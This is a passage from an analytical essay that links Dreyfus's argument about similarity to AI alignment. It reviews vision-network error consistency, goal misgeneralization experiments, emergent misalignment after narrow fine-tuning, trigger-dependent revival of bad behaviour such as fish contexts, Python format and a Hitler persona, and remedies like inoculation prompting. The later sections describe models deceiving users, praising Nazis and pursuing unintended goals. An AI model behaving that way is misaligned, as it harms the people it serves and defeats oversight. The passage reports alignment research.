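In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied the measure to the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50, which is only slightly better than chance. The human figure is well below 1, so people's mistakes are partly individual or accidental. It also gives some idea of the κ to expect from a network that resembled people, but only for this kind of picture, because κ varies from one kind to another.

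A larger experiment gave more encouraging results. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 answers from 90 people about 17 sets of altered pictures, and tested 52 networks on the same pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows the results for three networks, averaged over all the sets.

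| | Correct answers (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9 | 0.169 |

CLIP made the most human-like mistakes of any network in the test, though people's mistakes were still substantially more consistent with each other's than with CLIP's. A network can become better at recognizing objects while its mistakes become less like people's. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million pictures, was by far the most accurate network and more accurate than the people, but the much weaker ResNet-50 made mistakes more like theirs.

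More accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures that combined conflicting shapes and textures. On sketches, some networks agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, which included pictures with noise, false colours or low contrast, greater accuracy did not make a network's mistakes more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues found that the size of the training collection had the largest effect on the kind of mistakes a network made. They could not fully explain CLIP's result. Training a ResNet-50 with labels produced by CLIP gave little improvement, and a version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 to process pictures did poorly.

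### Testing Dreyfus's three constraints

Dreyfus explained why people agree about similarity by pointing to brain structure, experience that depends on the body, and a shared sense of satisfaction. Researchers have tried to give networks each of these, but their versions only loosely resemble the human ones.

The clearest test of brain-like structure involved CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system. Unlike a standard convolutional network, it has feedback connections that let it process a picture repeatedly. At the time, it had the best results on Brain-Score, a set of tests that includes how well a network's activity predicts the firing of primate nerve cells. But when Geirhos and colleagues tested it in 2020 on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, its κ with people was 0.066, no better than the 0.068 of the ordinary ResNet-50. AlexNet, which is older and simpler,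 scored 0.080. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were very consistent with each other, with a κ of 0.711.

Training pictures seem to matter more than architecture. In the 2021 experiment, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs, had a κ of 0.68 with each other on outlines. Two ResNet-50 networks had a κ of only 0.10 when one was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs repainted in various styles. These results make it less likely that a network must share the brain's architecture to generalize as people do. That architecture could still contribute, because CORnet-S copied only some of its features and was trained on ImageNet rather than on anything like a monkey's or a person's experience.

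One could also train a network to reproduce the brain's activity instead of copying its layout. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) cites work by Joel Dapello and others, who reported that matching a network's representations to activity in a macaque's visual cortex made its behaviour more like people's. If this holds up, networks can learn useful similarities from the brain by using its activity as training data.

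Dreyfus's second constraint was the order and frequency of experience. EcoSet, a collection of pictures, tests part of it. Its makers wanted the pictures to reflect what matters in human life better than ImageNet's do, and hoped that networks trained on them would perceive things more as people do. But in the odd-one-out task, these networks agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did. EcoSet changes which things a network is shown and how often, but it does not reproduce the order in which a child meets them or the views a child gets by moving around.

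In "Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child" (2020), Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained networks on video from a camera on a child's head, which is closer to what a child sees than ordinary photographs are. In self-supervised learning, the training program generates tasks from unlabelled data, such as recognizing that two altered pictures come from the same original. Geirhos and colleagues list the study among several that had reported greater similarity between self-supervised networks and human perception. In their own experiment, which used networks trained on ordinary photographs, self-supervised training made only a marginal difference.

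If training on video from a child's head camera made a network more human-like, this would support Dreyfus's view that bodies shape human similarities, because the child's body determines what the camera records. But the result would also be awkward for him, because the network would have gained this benefit from a recording, without having a body itself.

Networks also seem to pick up a sense of up and down, which Dreyfus said a network without a body would lack. Geirhos and colleagues found that turning pictures by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The drop counted as a weakness in the test, but it shows that the networks had learned a preferred orientation from people's photographs.

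Satisfaction is harder to test. The answers about THINGS do not supply it, because nobody in the task wanted anything from the objects. Developers of language models often use a signal that is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind. They ask people to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A program learns to predict these choices by assigning each answer a numerical reward, r, with a formula like the one for the odd-one-out task:

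probability of preferring answer A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For instance, rewards of 2 and 1 give answer A a probability of about 0.73. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-reward answers.

This partly fills the role that Dreyfus gave to satisfaction, because the model comes to treat two requests as similar if the same kind of answer pleases people in both. It can learn that Goodman's glass of dyed water belongs with the plain water without being thirsty itself.

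In preference training, the people who compare the answers are the ones who feel satisfied or dissatisfied, and they usually judge a description of a thing instead of the thing itself. A thirsty person who drinks from the wrong glass finds out at once, but someone reading advice about the glasses may approve of a mistake. People can also sense whether things are going well in situations that no trainer foresaw. The model has only a learned prediction of what people would approve, and that prediction must itself generalize to new cases. Preference training therefore imitates the effect of satisfaction where people have given enough judgments, but elsewhere it gives the model no independent way to check its judgments of similarity.

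### Borrowed similarities

Human-made data could explain much of the agreement between people and networks. People take the photographs, write the captions, choose the categories and answer the odd-one-out questions. One can see this as refuting Dreyfus, because networks without bodies acquire human judgments of similarity, or as confirming his view, because those judgments had to come from creatures with bodies. Which reading is better depends partly on how much people have to supply.

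A network can learn to judge some similarities as people do without captions or labels. An early version of the self-supervised network DINO learned from photographs without any text. People had decided what to photograph, but they had not told the network which pictures were alike. Before any training on human judgments, DINO chose the majority's answer for 62.9 per cent of the triplets drawn from within one category. A single person matched the majority 65.9 per cent of the time.

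For broadly different categories, none of the networks in that comparison reached 58 per cent before training on human judgments, not even those that had learned from pictures with text. This fits the finding about people's dimensions. Two dogs look alike to almost any observer, human or machine, but people group a dog with a fish mainly because of what they know and care about. Dreyfus's objection is stronger for this second kind of similarity, which networks had to learn from people's answers.

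The networks did not need a human answer for every case, however. People judged 1,854 objects, the teacher extended those judgments, and networks trained on the result then predicted what other people would say about new triplets. If the networks merely captured their trainers' intelligence, as Dreyfus said of supervised training, they did so in a form that applied well beyond the examples. The tests used recognizable pictures of natural scenes and objects, so they do not show whether the networks would agree with people about stranger cases.

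People also learn some similarities from others. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue, an ordering that sighted people got from their eyes. So a learner can acquire at least part of a similarity without the sense it originally depended on. This does not show that a learner can do without a body, since a blind person has other senses, a human brain and human needs, and learned to speak among people. Words also can't convey everything about a similarity. Knowing that orange lies between red and yellow would not help anyone decide whether two shades of orange paint match.

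A language model has far less in common with the people whose words it learns from, but it learns from many more of their words. Some of what it picks up seems human in ways nobody intended. Millière reports that both people and language models tend to reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible, even though the content doesn't affect the logic. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with them may not always be desirable.

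Dreyfus thought that the similarities people see arise from human brains, bodies and needs. This can be true even if networks borrow those similarities from human data, since the data come from people who have all three. He also thought it overwhelmingly likely that a network without a body would not respond to the same similarities as people. That now looks wrong for familiar objects in ordinary pictures, where networks can predict people's judgments about as well as one person can predict the majority's.

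The similarity judgments a network learns from people can also go out of date. If a new disease made certain animals dangerous to touch, people would soon start grouping those animals together, but a network trained on older judgments would need new data or an explanation to do the same.

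## Can an AI system learn a different goal or concept from the one intended?

Dreyfus expected a network that judged similarity very differently from people to be incompetent in the human world. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, also start from the fact that more than one rule fits the training examples. But they worry about a system that acts very competently for the wrong purpose. Such a system would be more dangerous than the incompetent one Dreyfus expected.

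### Tanks and smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, took this step in "Magical Categories", a 2008 essay attacking a proposal that Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would not make this mistake.

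Yudkowsky answered with the tank story. In his version, the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, not sunny ones as in Dreyfus's. There is no evidence that he got the story from Dreyfus. He wrote that he had seen several versions but never found the original, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that he cited only a secondary source for the story.

His argument is nevertheless close to Dreyfus's. The coloured squares and circles allowed only 16 rules, but there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 points, and the number of ways to sort them into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. If a trainer labels some smiles "yes" and some frowns, cats and boats "no", the labels fit both a rule that counts a tiny smiley face as a smile and one that does not, so the learner's inductive bias determines which rule it learns.

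Yudkowsky adds that the boundaries of concepts such as "good" depend on everything people value, including considerations nobody has yet had reason to think about. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman on life support with severe brain damage. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder, because no one in ancient Greece faced that question. This is a good example of a gap in the training data, but people disagreed about Schiavo too, so a machine that gave the "wrong" answer would not necessarily have missed a concept that people share.

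### Lacking a concept or not acting on it

An AI system can fail to use the intended concept in two ways. It may lack the concept, like the network whose only input was colour, or it may have the concept but base its output on a different one. For example, a network whose representation separates squares from circles perfectly will still answer "no" for the blue square if its output depends only on colour. The models that miscounted the dogs' legs are a real case, since the extra leg was in their representations but did not affect their answers.

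Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant may know that Alice prefers video calls and still book restaurants, or even mislead her about the risk of infection to get her to go. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, linked to his own post "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title describes this possibility.

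Training a network on human similarity judgments helps it learn a concept it lacks, but does not determine which of its concepts will control its behaviour. The odd-one-out tests of vision networks cannot detect this problem because they measure a network's representations, not how the network uses them. If a system has learned an unintended goal, such as getting people to go to restaurants, understanding people better may even make it better at persuading them.

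When a system has the right concept but ignores it, developers have the advantage that the information is somewhere inside the system. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for it with interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal computation. They warn that training against these techniques might produce a model that can deceive in ways the techniques don't detect.

### Coins, mazes and shields

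In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers meant to teach. The reward during training is correct. (Hibbard's proposal also had a problem with the reward itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine with a perfect grasp of "smile" might wire people's faces into permanent smiles.)

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an AI system learning a different goal from the one intended. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally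 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

"Get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, just as shape and colour both fit the red squares and blue circles. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward learned two different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the reward estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the network ran through it all 114 times it got there.

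Another experiment closely resembles the squares-and-circles example. Researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The network chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Calling this a mistake would be unfair, since the training gave no hint whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might have chosen the gem too.

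Some of the networks that Shah and colleagues describe had the information they needed, so their errors are harder to excuse. In one game, a network earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Networks trained on games of 100 steps did not do this.

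In another case, which the researchers did not design to fail, a network had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner who did so. When the researchers replaced this partner with one who always took a wrong order, the network followed the new partner too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The network received its penalties as an input, so it could in principle have detected that following the new partner was a mistake.

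The language model Gopher made a milder mistake. Its prompt contained ten example sums, each with two unknown quantities whose values it had to request before calculating the answer. Given 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6.

These experiments do not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The CoinRun network may also have had no useful concept of a coin, since its estimates of future reward were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The shield and sphere examples are better evidence that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when it is capable of pursuing the right one.

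### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Language models can learn a much broader lesson from their training than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code with requests that explained it was for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of the open model Qwen2.5.

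The size of the effect varies widely. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 25 per cent after training on bad legal advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates were 27, 35 and 27 per cent after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively. Most answers were still acceptable, so it would be an exaggeration to say that these models had acquired a single new goal.

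Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, car maintenance or mathematics, and every subject produced misalignment. They then broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, each a direction in its representation, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence was one they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity largely suppressed their misalignment. In some cases the feature's activity revealed a problem before the ordinary test questions did.

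This suggests that the model already had a concept of a certain kind of bad character, probably from pretraining, and that the fine-tuning increased this concept's influence on its answers rather than teaching it a new one. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though the model received only a numerical reward for wrong answers and had no examples to copy.

The generalization also resembles one that people make. Most of us would expect a programmer who secretly puts security holes into other people's code to be untrustworthy in other ways, but we would not think this of someone who does it for a class on security. The models seem to have made much the same distinction. So a human-like sense of which actions go together may help to cause emergent misalignment, and making the model judge similarity more as humans do would not obviously prevent it.

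But some of the training data that produce the effect contain nothing a person would call wicked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned too. Popular tastes did not have this effect. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) from a model trained on aesthetic preferences were misaligned. The rate was 4.5 per cent for scatological preferences. The paper compares these figures with the 4 per cent that Kaczér and colleagues found for insecure code, and concludes that unusual but harmless data can be enough to produce the effect. This is a good reason not to read a small rate as a sign of malice. It does not explain the rates of 25 per cent and more after training on bad advice, though the models and tests were not all the same.

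Kaczér and colleagues cite work that helps explain why a model would learn the broad lesson instead of learning only to write bad code. Soligo and others found that general misalignment requires smaller changes to a model's connection strengths than narrow misalignment does, and is more stable. The same kind of bias made kernel regression go by shape when shape had the larger weight. In a model that has already learned about bad characters, "be a bad assistant" takes less adjustment than "put security holes in code", even though it may look like the more complicated rule to the person who prepared the data.

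### Would a capable system share our concepts anyway?

The main opposing view about missing concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, championed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. This is the hypothesis that the structure of the world leads capable systems to many of the concepts that people use. If this is right, a trainer only has to select the right concept from a fairly short list, instead of describing it among the 2-to-the-2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possibilities.

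A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made a related point in 2008, that the ability to form reliable deep abstractions is perhaps the key to intelligence. Another reader concluded that a machine unable to tell happy people from smiley faces would fail in many other ways before it could fill a galaxy with smiley faces. Bensinger replied that the first dangerous systems might be clever enough to design better AI but too limited to understand human values.

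The agreement among networks, and between networks and people, about which things are alike gives the hypothesis some support. Training OpenAI's models on wrong car maintenance advice and rewarding them for bad legal advice both bring out the same "toxic persona", which is also awkward for Yudkowsky's view. The models seem to already have a category for bad conduct that is at least roughly like ours.

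The models may have learned the category from human data, so none of this shows that it comes from the world itself. A system trained mostly on other data might not learn it. The concept "tree" would help any learner predict a forest, but what counts as a good life depends on what people care about. Networks that agree about ordinary things could still disagree about strange new cases like the smiley faces.

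If the hypothesis is true, a system is less likely to lack the concept its trainers meant, but it may still act on a different one. For example, the toxic persona is a concept people immediately recognize, but nobody wanted it to control the answers.

### More varied examples

Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, and the network became much more likely to pursue it. Randomising more levels helped further. In one of the mazes, however, a network kept heading for the corner where the reward had usually been, even after the researchers began to vary the reward's position within a small region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another CoinRun agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, pursued the right goal.

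Trainers can add the right examples only if they know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or the low price of clean water. A system could instead keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals conflict. It would then ask about the blue square before acting. But if it had to wait until all the goals agreed, it might hardly ever act.

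For language models, the nearest equivalent is to mix ordinary, helpful examples into the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples after the insecure code was enough to remove the misalignment that their tests detected. Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such tests can miss misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes containing poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

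The rule "behave badly when fish is involved, and well otherwise" fits both the poisonous and the harmless recipes, so the model may have learned from the additional data when to behave badly. Training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave a similar result. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers under normal conditions, but 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them as Python code. Training on ten thousand helpful examples after the insecure code worked much better. The rate with the Python format fell to 0.4 per cent, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

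### Explaining the bad behaviour away

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that accompany the training data but not the answers. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

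Their explanation is that the instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so there is little error left for training to correct, and most of the change goes into learning capitals. This is like telling the network beforehand why all the squares were red. The instruction has to describe the unwanted trait, since a similar one that left it out had no effect. To prevent emergent misalignment, the researchers trained the model with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction after training, the misalignment almost disappeared, though the model could still write insecure code.

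The instruction can also overcorrect. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes training that favoured playful and brief answers. Asking for brevity during training kept most of the playfulness and removed almost all the brevity. But when an instruction produced more of a trait than the training favoured, training could reduce the trait below its original level.

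Another remedy is preventive steering, in which researchers find the direction in the model's activity that separates "evil" answers from helpful ones and add it during fine-tuning. Because the added direction already pushes the model toward evil answers, fine-tuning is less likely to build that tendency into the model itself. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the model should behave normally.

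Kaczér and colleagues compared these and other remedies on the small Qwen model. They also checked whether the model still learned the narrow task, even when that task was to give bad advice, because customers would have little use for a remedy that stops a model from learning. Each figure in the table is the percentage of misaligned answers from a single training run.

| Remedy during training | General questions, after insecure code | General questions, after bad medical advice | Medical questions, after bad medical advice |
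|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Keep internal activity close to the original model's | 3.6 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| Preventive steering | 0.1 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Add 5 per cent selected harmless examples | 0.3 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The best all-round method was to add harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. Preventive steering removed slightly more misalignment but interfered with learning. In a test with reinforcement learning, ordinary training raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent, but with strong steering towards evil, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. Penalizing any change in the model's answers also reduced misalignment, but it prevented the model from learning an artificial arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings.

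Using a penalty to keep the model's internal activity similar to that of a well-behaved model had almost no effect. This is some evidence that a model's representations can stay much the same while its behaviour changes, although the penalty may have been too weak.

### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation has the same weakness as mixing in harmless examples, because the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking answers that all fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers when a question used the unusual format from the training. To inoculate models, the researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting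 models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent from the prompt, but did so nearly every time when it was included. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some models claim to be Hitler in up to 90 per cent of their answers and others in none, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the claim. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, so the result depends heavily on the details.

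Training a model on answers it had written itself reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction. When it had written the training answers itself, other instructions did not bring out any broader misalignment. The original instruction still did in about 12 per cent of answers, compared with about 22 per cent when another model had written the training answers. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, which probably also learn from their own answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a model's statements about itself to the training data worked better than adding harmless examples or using inoculation, but the comparison covers only one model and one set of odd aesthetic tastes.

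All these tests depend on researchers guessing which prompts might revive the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that revived it more strongly produced internal activity closer to the activity under the inoculating instruction. This closeness predicted revival better than comparisons of the wording alone. As Dreyfus argued, which situations count as the same again depends on the network's own similarities, but here researchers can measure them. A developer who wrote the inoculating instruction can search for other prompts close to it, but one who does not know that the training data contained a misleading pattern has no instruction to compare prompts with.
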